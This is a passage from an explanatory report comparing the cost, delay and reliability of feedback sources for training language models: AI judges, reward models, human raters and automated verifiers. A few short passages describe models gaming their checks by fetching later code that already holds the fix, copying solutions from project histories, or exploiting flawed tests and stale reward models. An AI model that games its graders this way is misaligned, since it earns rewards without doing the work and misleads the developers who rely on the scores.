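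| Source of the scores | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge, Luna, short explanation | $73 | $580 |
| Direct judge, Sol, short explanation | $1,450 | $11,600 |
| Direct judge, Sol, 2,000 reasoning tokens | $14,300 | $114,000 |
| Direct judge, GPT-6.2 Astra, 2,000 reasoning tokens | $57,000 | $456,000 |
| Reward model, AI labels from Sol with short explanations | $470 | $840 |
| Reward model, human labels at 67 cents | $61,700 | $62,100 |
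| Crowd raters, one judgement per answer | $107,000 | $853,000 |

Having specialists score every answer, at $63 a judgement, would cost about $40 million per pass.

The reward model trained on human labels costs far more than Sol with reasoning at first, but becomes cheaper on the fifth pass. If the reward model goes out of date during the eight passes and the developer has to replace all 92,000 labels once, Sol with reasoning is cheaper again.

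A reward model also makes an expensive AI judge affordable. Having GPT-6.2 Astra label 92,000 pairs with reasoning costs about $16,400, and a reward model trained on those labels can then score all eight passes for about $425 more. Having Astra score every answer itself would cost $456,000. Lee and colleagues instead used the smallest of their three PaLM 2 models as the direct judge, to save computing.

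All these sums use list prices. A company that judges with its own model pays for the computers and electricity, which presumably cost it less than it charges customers.

### Checking the judge

An AI judge's mistakes also cost money to find and correct. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries in each pair, their largest model still picked the summary in the same position for 18% of pairs, the mid-sized model for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In these cases, the largest model usually picked the first summary, and the other two almost always picked the second.

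When a judge's two answers conflict, their average is closer to 50–50, and the reward model learns little from that pair. To get 1,000 pairs with consistent verdicts, a developer would need to label about 1,220 with the largest model or 2,270 with the smallest. The small model could still be cheaper, because small models today often cost at least 20 times less per token than large ones, but the price per usable label falls by less than the price per token. These are old models, and a newer small one may be more consistent.

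The team also had the judge write 16 different explanations for each order of the summaries and averaged the results, which took 32 readings per label instead of the usual two. The labels then matched human preferences 73–76% of the time, down from 78%. At the GPT-4 prices in the team's estimate, 32 readings would cost 91 cents, more than a human label. The team suggests that the judge may write poorer explanations when it has to vary them at random.

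The 78% comes from comparing the judge with people, which requires human labels. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task from existing data sets. A developer with a new task would have to buy the labels for this check. At 67 cents each, they would cost $2,000 to $2,700, around five times as much as 92,000 short labels from Sol, which cost about $420.

In specialist fields the difference is much larger. Having physicians label 3,000 examples at $63 each would cost about $190,000. Labeling about 260 examples would cost about $16,000 and is enough to estimate a 78% agreement rate to within five percentage points. But Lee and colleagues were choosing between prompts whose agreement with people differed by only two points, which a sample of 260 can't reliably detect.

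The developer may also need to repeat the check if the judge changes. Lee and colleagues warn that the PaLM 2 models Google sells could change, so others might not get exactly the same results. The same problem arises when a developer switches to a cheaper judge, which could agree with people more or less often than the old one.

### The cost of a rubric

If the judge works from a rubric, writing the rubric adds to the cost. Lambert reports that developers generally create a separate rubric for every training prompt, usually with a language model, and that the costs add up. He reprints instructions for generating rubrics for science questions, under which a model writes seven to 20 criteria, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a weight.

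A rubric from Sol costs 3.3 cents if the model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 3,000, so rubrics for 10,000 prompts cost $330. This is cheap partly because the instructions include an ideal answer for the model to work from. If a specialist has to write that answer, most of the cost is still for human work.

A specialist's rubric for a task like Katya's costs $270, as worked out earlier, so rubrics for 10,000 prompts would cost $2.7 million. With 64 answers per prompt, the rubric cost per grading is $4.22 for one pass and 53 cents for eight. To bring it below one cent, the judge would have to use each rubric more than 27,000 times, which would take more than 420 passes.

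Writing a general rubric for each field and having an AI judge work out the details for each prompt can save money, and Lambert describes this as common practice. If specialists wrote 50 general rubrics at $270 each, the total would be $13,500, or about 2 cents per grading for a single pass of 640,000 gradings. Over eight passes, the cost would fall to about a quarter of a cent per grading.

The judge also has to read the rubric every time it grades an answer. If the question, the rubric and the instructions come to 2,000 tokens, reading them 640,000 times costs $2,560 at Sonnet 5.5's price. Anthropic lets customers store text and charges 5% of the normal price whenever the model reads it again. Storing the text once for each prompt and reusing it for the other 63 answers would cut this cost to about $180. The basic version keeps the text for five minutes, so the developer would need to grade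 the answers to each prompt together. The discount doesn't apply to the text the judge writes, which accounts for most of the total bill with a reasoning judge.

### Falling prices and longer answers

The price of AI output at a fixed level of ability has fallen fast. According to Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field cited in Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026), the price of using a model that scored about as well as GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024.

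For more recent models, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of "very roughly" five to ten each year. Epoch AI warns that the estimate may partly reflect how progress is measured. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on standard tests than in other work. If this is also true of judging, a cheap judge could score as well as an expensive one on a test and still give worse feedback in training.

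Prices dropped again in the summer of 2026, and Woolf (2026) lists the changes by date in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna in June at $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, then cut both prices by 80% at the end of July. In September it released GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written. Lee and colleagues' label, with its short explanation, would have cost 0.24 cents with the first Luna at its launch price and costs 0.02 cents with the latest, a tenfold drop in under three months. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that OpenAI credits the September cuts to more efficient ways of running its models. Woolf thinks competition also contributed, since customers can switch models easily.

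According to TecAdmin, Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon in November at temporary discount prices of $2 and $10, both set to double at the end of the month.

Lambert describes the cost of human labour as roughly constant, so as AI gets cheaper, the cost gap between human and AI labels widens, provided the judge's task and the length of its answers stay the same.

Tokens have become cheaper since Lee and colleagues made their estimate, but answers have become longer. The price per million tokens has fallen from $30 for GPT-4 to $2 for Sol for tokens read, and from $60 to $10 for tokens written. At Sol's prices, a label with a short explanation costs less than a twelfth of the original 5.7 cents. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning, it costs 4.5 cents, only about a fifth less than the original. A developer who moved from GPT-4 with a short explanation to GPT-6.2 Astra with reasoning would pay three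 times as much per label.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this is a lasting problem, because reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, and somebody has to pay for those outputs every time. Epoch AI agrees that there is a cost but expects it to shrink, partly because newer models can reach the same result with fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

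OpenAI also says its latest models use fewer tokens than their predecessors, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. This is the seller's claim about work such as programming, so a developer would have to count the tokens used on real judging tasks to find out whether the saving applies there too.

Developers may also spend the savings on better judges. A judge that can compare two summaries of a Reddit post may be no use for checking a legal argument, so as the trained model takes on harder work, the developer may need a stronger judge or more reasoning from the current one. Something similar is happening in the wider market. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many models, showing that the average cost per token has fallen to 43% of its April 2026 level while total spending has risen.

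## What does an automated verifier cost?

An automated verifier costs a lot to build but very little to run. Most of the money goes into creating the task, its environment and its tests, so the average cost per score depends on how many attempts the developer can grade before the task stops being useful.

Running a check usually means renting a computer for a few minutes. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reports that OSGym, a system for running many simulated computers at once, costs 20 to 30 cents a day per computer. At that rate, a ten-minute test suite costs about a fifth of a cent to run. Some software needs a bigger machine, but even at ten times the price, a check would cost about 2 cents.

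A few checks are expensive because the work being tested is a long computation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives an example from The Well, a benchmark for models that predict how physical systems behave. To score one new model design, a developer has to train it at five settings on each of 16 data sets, for a total of 80 runs of 12 hours each. That takes 960 hours on an H100 AI chip and costs about $2,400. An AI system learning to design such models by trial and error would spend that much on every attempt.

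### Building a software task

Coding tasks for training usually start from a bug that programmers have already fixed. Open-source projects often publish a description of the bug, the fix, and the tests that came with it. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu et al., 2026) describes how AI agents did most of the work of turning such records into training tasks.

The first step was to rebuild the project's code as it stood before the fix, with the right versions of Python and the other software it depends on. An agent read the project's installation notes and wrote instructions for a container, a package that runs the same way on different machines. This step often fails. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a paper on a coding model, used a simpler procedure that chose a Python version based on the code's age, installed the listed components and added any others that the tests showed were missing. It worked for 3,846 of about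 6,380 tasks.

Fu and colleagues used each bug's original description as the task. They left out bugs with no description, but some of the remaining descriptions revealed too much about the fix. One named both the file and the text to change.

The team used the programmers' fix as a reference solution to check the tests. The verifier doesn't compare the model's code with it, since there may be many good ways to fix a bug. An agent picked out the tests that concerned the bug and wrote extra ones where necessary. These tests had to fail on the broken code and pass on the fixed code. If they didn't, the agents got a report on what went wrong and tried again. Another agent searched the logs for scripts that reported success without testing anything.

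The team then had an existing model attempt each task four times and kept the successful attempts at tasks it had solved once or twice. Tasks that a model always or never solves are of little use for reinforcement learning, because common training methods rely on the difference between good and bad attempts at the same task.

Trial runs can also reveal that a model is passing without doing the work. In a survey that Epoch AI published in early 2026, people in the industry told Barber and Denain that models sometimes look up a solution or open a later version of the code that already contains the fix. The builder then has to block that route and test the task again, and one founder said this takes "many many iterations". Fu and colleagues discarded every attempt that used `git pull`, a command that downloads newer code.

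The team built 45,320 working environments, each with one task, from about 572,000 code changes. Construction took about two weeks on 64 machines and cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment. Trial runs and selection cost another $576,000 and left roughly 9,000 good environments, bringing the total cost to about $163 per good environment. This figure somewhat overstates the cost of an environment, because the trial runs also produced about 13,000 successful attempts that the team used as training examples.

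Developers can also create more tasks from a project they have already set up by adding bugs to it. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-smith, which uses a language model to add bugs to working code and keeps those that break at least one existing test. The project's own tests can then grade many tasks.

*SWE-World* (2026) avoids the set-up work by using a language model to predict what the code would do instead of running it. Training on this feedback raised the share of problems a coding model solved in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems, from 6.2% to 52%. Further reinforcement learning, also without running any code, brought it to 55%. Skipping the set-up makes many more projects usable, but the verifier is now another model, and its predictions can be wrong.

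### Paying for new tasks

Fu and colleagues' tasks were cheap because programmers had already written the bug reports, fixes and many of the tests for free. Much office work has no such public record, so developers have to pay people to invent the tasks and their materials.

Those materials can be extensive. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation* describes a simulated lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 invented documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate. Inc. Russia reports that Halluminate, a start-up that sells simulated financial work, published a test in which one task came with 160 files, 21 letters and the minutes of four meetings.

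Barber and Denain asked 18 people, nine in calls and nine by text or email, what developers pay for such work. Several agreed on $200 to $2,000 per task. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Some of the 18 work for start-ups that sell RL environments and have an interest in making these prices seem normal, but a researcher at a newer AI developer confirmed the $200 to $2,000 range.

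Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The same researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said $1 million or more was common. At $1,000 a task, a $400,000 contract would buy 400 tasks.

Developers pay four to five times as much to be a task's only customer, according to two founders, so a $1,000 task would cost $4,000 to $5,000. The premium compensates the vendor for the sales it gives up and stops competitors from training on the same task, but it doesn't make the verifier more accurate.

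For work on a computer screen, the developer also needs a copy of the software. Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a copied website at about $20,000. They report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for users. Two hundred would cost $4 million, but developers buy each copy once and reuse it for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good replica of a complicated product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, costs around $300,000.

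One copy can support hundreds of tasks. If a developer writes 300 tasks for each, the website adds $67 to the cost of a task and the Slack replica adds $1,000. These figures assume that the copy works. A researcher at an AI developer complained to Barber and Denain that many vendors use AI to hastily build buggy websites that are useless for training.

### Spreading the price over many attempts

Suppose a developer buys a task for $1,000 and uses it in five training runs, with the model attempting it 64 times in each. That gives 320 scores at $3.13 each, excluding the cost of machine time. With the same use, a $200 task would cost 63 cents per score and a $2,000 task would cost $6.25.

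The numbers of attempts and runs come from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They took the 64 attempts from the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and assumed five runs, which they call conservative. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL tasks, and they argue that developers should pay more for them, which is easier to justify if each task is reused often.

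Having a specialist judge the attempts at $63 each would cost more than the $1,000 task after 16 attempts. Crowd raters at 17 cents per attempt would stay cheaper than the task for almost 6,000 attempts, if they could do the work. GPT-6.2 Sol, judging directly with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, would stay cheaper for about 45,000. These comparisons somewhat overstate the verifier's cost, because the $1,000 also pays for the task and its setting, which the developer needs however the attempts are graded.

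Some of the 320 scores are more useful than others. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. At a 2% success rate, about 27% of 64-attempt runs will contain only failures (0.98^64 ≈ 0.27), and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Excluding those runs raises the cost per useful score from $3.13 to $4.31.

A task can also become too easy, and one suggestion in the survey was to drop it once the model passes about 70% of the time. If that happens after a single run, the $1,000 pays for only 64 scores, at $15.63 each.

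Developers therefore have to keep buying harder tasks. Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, told Inc. Russia that environments need to become about twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. He sells environments, so he has a financial interest in this claim, but the 70% rule also implies that tasks stop being useful as models improve.

### Answer keys and proof checkers

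Automatically checking a maths problem with a single answer requires only the correct answer and a short matching program, while some other tasks need a simulated office or a copied website. The same program can check thousands of problems, provided it treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

Most of the cost is in finding a good problem. If a textbook already supplies the answer, the answer key costs almost nothing. If a mathematician paid $125 an hour spends two hours writing a new problem, the customer pays $375 through a vendor like Mercor, or $1.17 per score over 320 attempts. If the model already solves three problems in four, the cost rises to the $1,500 worked out earlier, or $4.69 per score. That is more than the $3.13 per score for the $1,000 task.

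A proof checker such as Lean doesn't need an answer key. Mathematicians write a statement in the checker's formal language, the model writes a proof in the same language, and the program checks that every step follows from the rules. Lean is free, and a developer can use it on any number of statements expressible in its language without writing new tests for each.

Somebody still has to write the formal statement, and mistakes are easy to make. Suppose the model has to prove that some nonzero whole number has a square equal to five times itself. The intended answer is 5, but if the formal version leaves out "nonzero", the model can use zero and the checker will accept the proof. If a specialist on the same pay needs half an hour to write and check a statement, it costs the customer about $94, or 29 cents per score over 320 attempts.

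The table compares these costs, excluding the computing needed to run the checks and generate the model's attempts. The two mathematical examples use the working times assumed above.

| Task | Cost to build or buy | Cost per score over 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Software task from public records, before trial runs | $20 | 6 cents |
| Software task from public records, after trial runs and selection | $163 | 51 cents |
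| Formal statement for a proof checker | $94 | 29 cents |
| New maths problem with an answer key | $375 | $1.17 |
| Commissioned task | $200–2,000 | $0.63–6.25 |
| Exclusive use of a $1,000 task | $4,000–5,000 | $12.50–15.63 |
| Rare, very complex software task | $20,000 | $62.50 |

At the top price, a score costs almost exactly as much as a $63 specialist judgement.

### Paying for faulty tests

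These prices hold only if the tests are right, and tests for software tasks are often wrong. The best evidence is from two audits OpenAI published in 2026, though both covered benchmarks used to measure what models can do, rather than tasks bought for training.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many problems in an earlier benchmark had faulty tests or vague instructions. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers later reviewed each of 138 of those problems, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

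Some tests were too strict. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests required a new function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a model could fix the problem correctly and still fail. Other tests covered work that the description left out. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one.

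The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 tries. Problems with unfair tests are more likely to end up in such a group. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 could contain more, especially ones whose tests let bad code through, because a model would tend to pass those and the audit covered only problems that o3 often failed.

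OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their review found 249 broken. Neither count includes any broken tasks that the filter missed.

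In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant audited the whole set and found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also counts tasks whose tests let incomplete work pass. Without the tasks where this was the main fault, OpenAI's two reviews give about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the participant's range. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

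If 30% of the tasks a developer bought at $1,000 each were broken, each working task would effectively cost $1,429, and each score from it would cost $4.46 instead of $3.13. These increases reflect only the money wasted on broken tasks. Until someone finds those tasks, training on them also penalizes the model for good work or rewards it for unfinished work.

The rate for training tasks could be higher or lower than 30%. Fu and colleagues built their training tasks from the same kind of public records as these benchmarks, and their checks missed some problems. In one of their examples, the program is supposed to check a full identification code, but the tests pass if it checks only the first seven characters. A vendor that writes tasks from scratch can avoid mismatches between old bug reports and old tests, but may make other mistakes.

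Finding the faults takes skilled people. Suppose an engineer who earns $120 an hour takes 20 minutes to review a task, and the customer pays $60 for the review. Three reviews of each of the original 1,699 problems would cost about $306,000, or $612 for each of the 500 that OpenAI kept. Six reviews of each problem in the later audit would add $360 apiece. If each review took an hour, these costs would triple.

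Reviewing a large training set with the same care would be hard to afford. Three $60 reviews for each of Fu and colleagues' 45,320 environments would cost about $8.2 million, nine times what the team spent on construction. Reviewing only the 9,000 that survived selection would cost $1.6 million, more than the entire project.

AI agents can do much of this checking for less. If an agent reads a million tokens and writes 50,000 while investigating a task, one investigation costs $2.50 at Sol's prices, while five engineers would cost $300. Five investigations would cost $12.50, plus the time of whoever makes the final decision. But agents may miss faults that people notice. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that let incomplete work pass, while the agent-led review put the figure at 4.1%.

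## How long does each source take to answer?

A physician might judge a model's medical advice in 20 minutes, but the developer could easily wait a month for the result. Finding the physician, agreeing on what counts as good advice, and collecting enough judgements for training each take longer than reading the answer.

How late a judgement arrives depends on three lengths of time. One is the time the grader spends on it, which ranges from less than a second for a short proof to 20 minutes or more for the physician. Another is the time until delivery, which adds any waiting before and after the grading and gives the full turnaround. The last is the interval between updates, since each update changes the model a little. A useful way to combine them is:

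**delay in updates = turnaround / time between updates**

If training updates the model every ten minutes and labels arrive in weekly batches, the label for an output produced at the start of the week arrives 1,008 updates later.

In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, and each update took 17.5 minutes. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by its staff Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

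| Turnaround | Updates every 10 minutes | Every 17.5 minutes | Every 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes (a physician who starts at once) | 2 | 1.1 | under 0.1 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 week | 1,008 | 576 | 34 |
| 6 weeks | 6,048 | 3,456 | 202 |
| 6 months | about 26,000 | about 15,000 | about 870 |

These figures are calculated as if training continued while the labels were being collected. In practice, developers either pause training until the labels arrive or use a reward model to score outputs in the meantime.

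Hiring more people gets a batch of feedback finished sooner without making any single judgement faster. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind had raters watch five-minute recordings of people giving instructions to an AI-controlled character in a simulated house. The raters clicked whenever the character made progress or a mistake, about 14 times per recording. Playing all 364,690 recordings once at normal speed would take about 30,000 hours. About 760 full-time raters could watch them all in a week, but each would still need about five minutes per recording, or slightly less if they skipped uneventful parts.

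### A six-week labelling contract

According to Lambert, anyone buying human preference data when the field is moving quickly first has to find a vendor. Good vendors have more work than they can handle and favour customers with big budgets or famous names, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. The buyer and vendor then agree on instructions, which are long documents covering many priorities and awkward cases.

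Buyers have to book raters in high-demand fields, such as mathematics and coding, weeks in advance. Vendors schedule their workers' time, so a buyer that would rather have them label outputs from the next version of its model can't always move the booking.

The labels then arrive in weekly batches. Lambert gives the example of a fairly small contract that costs about $500,000 over six weeks, or about $83,000 a week. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, and hopes the labels will improve its model by the fourth or fifth week. If the buyer booked the raters four weeks ahead, the fifth batch arrives nine weeks after the booking, enough time for 9,072 ten-minute updates.

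The buyer also needs training and testing tools that can use the first batch of labels as soon as it arrives. Otherwise, the buyer can't tell the vendor what to change, and the data may be out of date before anyone trains on it. Some inexperienced teams reach the last weeks without any improvement and still have to collect labels on replies from a model they have little confidence in. Lambert also says some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

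This is one practitioner's account, and larger contracts can be very different. Lambert expects the process to get faster as vendors automate more of it.

### Llama 2 and its weekly batches

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes the same process on a much larger scale. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two variants of the model and marked how much better their choice was. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert counts 14 batches, or about 101,000 comparisons a week on average. If each comparison took five minutes, each week's batch would need about 210 full-time raters.

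Meta improved its reward model as the labels came in and used it to train five successive versions of the chat model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes Meta as typically repeating RLHF every week, but Meta produced the five versions from 14 weekly batches of labels, so a typical full cycle probably took closer to three weeks.

Before each new round of training, Meta collected labels on replies from the latest version of its model. This took longer than reusing old labels, but Meta warned in its paper that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on the new model's replies.

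### Why reward models go stale

Suppose the first version of the model gives short replies to the earlier question about opportunity cost, and raters prefer the ones that include an example. The reward model learns to give examples high scores. A few hundred updates later, nearly every reply has an example, and some have five. No rater has compared replies like these, so the reward model extends the old pattern and may score five weak examples above one good one.

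The problem tends to be worst among the best replies. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, explains that a reward model learns from the initial model's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores. It therefore has few examples from which to learn the difference between a good reply and a very good one, yet training steadily moves the language model towards replies where that difference matters.

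*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chat models already in public use, measured how well reward models predicted people's choices in later batches of labels. The reward models were right about 55–60% of the time on static chat data and 50–55% on interactive chats, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training on a later batch improved accuracy on that batch, while accuracy on older batches stayed the same or rose slightly.

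Some of those errors are unavoidable because people disagree about which reply is better. But adding a batch helped most with that same batch, which disagreement doesn't explain. The newer conversations probably differed from the older ones in ways the reward model had to learn.

The most direct remedy is to keep buying labels on the newest model's replies and retraining the reward model. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls this "iterated online RLHF". Crowd workers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed set of labels.

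*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) points out that shorter rounds help more, but halving the length of a round doubles the number of times the developer has to train new models. The paper's alternative is to adjust the reward model and the language model slightly as each batch of choices comes in, instead of training new ones. This removes the long retraining step, but a developer who gets labels once a week still has to wait a week for them.

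An AI judge that scores replies directly avoids both delays, which is partly why Lee and colleagues tried one, though its speed doesn't show that it trains an equally good model. If the judge scores a new kind of reply badly, the developer can change its prompt or replace it the same day. Checking the new judge against people's ratings would add back some of the delay.

Automated verifiers don't have this problem, because their rules don't depend on which version of the model wrote the answer. A verifier checking the sum of the primes below 20 accepts 77 at the first update and at the thousandth. But the tasks become less useful for training as the model improves.

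### How fast are automated graders?

*AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for running the proof checker Lean, tested 5,000 proofs of competition problems and found that the typical one took less than a second to check. That speed depends on keeping Lean's large mathematics library loaded. Restarting Lean for each proof roughly halved the number of proofs the service could check in a given time.

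Other proofs take much longer to check. *Lean-PEP* (2026) used Lean to verify mathematical guarantees about how well algorithms perform. Each check took 46 to 68 seconds on a laptop-class chip, although constructing the candidate took less than two seconds.

Proofs that are slow to check can delay an entire update. Milikic and colleagues ran 64 copies of Lean in parallel to check 1,024 proofs per update. This took about 420 seconds, or 40% of the training step. Each proof therefore used an average of about 26 seconds of one copy's time, including the time some copies spent idle while others finished.

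The team stopped any Lean check that ran longer than 60 seconds and gave the proof no reward. When they later gave a sample of these proofs more time, 58.1% of those that Lean could settle were correct. Only 3.6% of proofs hit the limit in a related test, so probably about 2% of all proofs were correct but got no reward because of the limit.

To save time, Milikic and colleagues trained language models to predict Lean's verdict. The predictions matched the verdict 87.8% of the time on a separate test set. During training, Lean and the predictors ran at the same time. When the predictors finished, after about 90 seconds, the system kept every verdict Lean had reached and used predictions for the rest.

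This shortened each training step by about 31%. After one pass through the training problems, the model solved 62.2% of a standard set of competition problems at the first attempt, compared with 62.4% when Lean did all the checking. But a single pass is a short test, and a longer run would give the model more chances to learn the wrong things from the predictors' mistakes.

With a 13-second limit on Lean, scoring also took about 90 seconds, but the trained model solved fewer problems than the one trained with predictions. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), however, tested limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds and suggests that tighter limits teach a model to write concise proofs, which may help it with new problems. Its model wrote proofs without first reasoning in ordinary language, and its longer proofs were more likely to contain errors, so the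 advantage may not carry over to other models. In both cases, a correct proof that takes too long to check counts as a failure, so the time limit changes which proofs earn a reward.

AI judges take longer when they have to investigate. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a judge that checks a software fix without running it. The judge writes two to four questions about the fix, sends a separate AI agent to search the code for each answer, and then gives a score. This took about three minutes per fix. Running the tests and using a simpler AI verifier were both quicker, and the faster of the two averaged 41 seconds.

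### When the model is slower than the grader

The model in that experiment spent an average of 2,308 seconds, or 38 minutes, on each attempt. The slowest grader took about three minutes, only 7.2% of the total time, so instant grading would have saved the developer little time.

Generation also takes the largest share of the time in shorter tasks. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time a training system spent on each stage while training medium-sized models on three kinds of tasks.

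| Work and grader | Writing answers | Grading | Updating the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, checked by rule | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Code, run against tests | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| Other tasks, scored by a small AI judge | 71% | 7% | 22% |

When a model writes answers during training, much of the time goes to waiting for a few very long ones. In one experiment, three quarters of the answers were no longer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000, and the system had to finish them before moving on. Gao and colleagues collected the prompts that led to long answers and ran them together in separate rounds. Combined with other improvements, this made training two to two and a half times as fast as with a widely used system.

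Grading takes up a larger share of each step when generation speeds up. If the model wrote its code in a third of the time and nothing else changed, the tests would take 23% of each step's time instead of 13%. The developer can avoid much of the grading delay by grading each answer as soon as it is ready, while the model is still writing the others.

Adding hardware doesn't always eliminate long waits. *PEARL* (2026) reports an experiment on software tasks in which the attempts took 81.8% of the time, even though they were given four times as many AI chips as model updates. Tasks that involve operating a computer can also be slow. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), an AI agent needed more than 40 minutes for one such task and spent most of that time planning and reflecting on its progress.

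A second agent took almost twice as long on the same task. It took 54 steps, and at each one it drafted several plans and had a judge compare them. So a judge that adds little time when it grades a finished attempt can slow the whole task when the agent uses it at every step.

On very short tasks, grading can easily take longer than the task itself. *Taming Scylla* (2026) tested coding agents on a trivial job that took them 25 to 41 seconds, and three AI judges took a total of 128 to 178 seconds to evaluate the result. This was an evaluation, not a training run, but a developer who used the judges in the same way during training would spend most of the time waiting for them.

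Human grading adds proportionally less delay when attempts are long. A programmer who took 20 minutes to review a 38-minute attempt would increase the total time by about half. But reviewing 1,024 attempts for one update would take 341 hours of work, and to finish in 20 minutes, the developer would need 1,024 programmers available at once.

To keep their chips busy, many developers now let the model write new attempts while it is still being trained on older ones. The new attempts then come from a slightly out-of-date version of the model. Gao and colleagues warn that this can make the trained model less accurate. Even if the grades are correct, they apply to answers the current model might no longer give.

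### Outcomes that take months

Sometimes the result takes time to appear. Cursor's users usually react within an hour of the model suggesting an edit, so their feedback fits into its five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as the model takes on longer jobs in the background and returns to the user every few hours or less often. They expect feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

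Other results take far longer. A school may need a year to find out whether an education plan helped a pupil, and a company may not know whether a program was well designed until its staff have spent months changing it. The developer can follow thousands of cases at once, but this doesn't shorten the wait for each result. Over six months, at one update every ten minutes, the model would be updated about 26,000 times, and the developer may have replaced it by the time the result arrives.

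Any judgement made before the real result is known measures something else. A teacher can say whether a plan looks sensible, an AI judge can check it against a rubric, and a test suite can show that a program works today. Cursor compared two versions partly by how often the model's edits stayed in the user's code. That is closer to the real result than an immediate thumbs-up, but people also keep bad code when they haven't noticed its faults.

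Using old records can partly avoid the wait. A developer could give the model details of past patients, ask it to predict how their treatment turned out, and check the answers immediately. This would reward good predictions, but it would not show whether the model's treatment plan would have worked better, because those patients never received that treatment.

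## What kinds of work can each source judge?

An AI judge asked to rate a reply from 1 to 10 will return a number for a chest-pain consultation, a merger plan or a poem in a language it handles badly. Readers can't tell from the number whether the judge could follow the work, so a timely judgement can still reveal little about the work's quality.

Crowd raters with no medical training who compare two answers about a drug dose will probably pick the clearer or more confident one. A program that only checks the dose against an answer key will miss dangerous advice elsewhere in the answer.

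Specialists can also end up judging work outside their field. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* estimates that four models answering 40 clinical cases would produce 1,600 to 2,000 pages. Grading them would take knowledge of three specialties, including heart procedures and the blood vessels of the brain, but a physician who knew only one of the three could still assign every grade.

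The table marks how well the evidence supports each source for seven kinds of work. "Shown" means that in a published result the source's judgements matched a trusted standard reasonably well or improved a trained model. "Plausible" means there is a good reason to expect useful judgements but no direct evidence. "Unsupported" means there is neither, not that the source failed a test. The table omits product users because what they can judge depends on who they are and what they use the model for.

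| Work | Specialists | Crowd raters | AI judges | Automated verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
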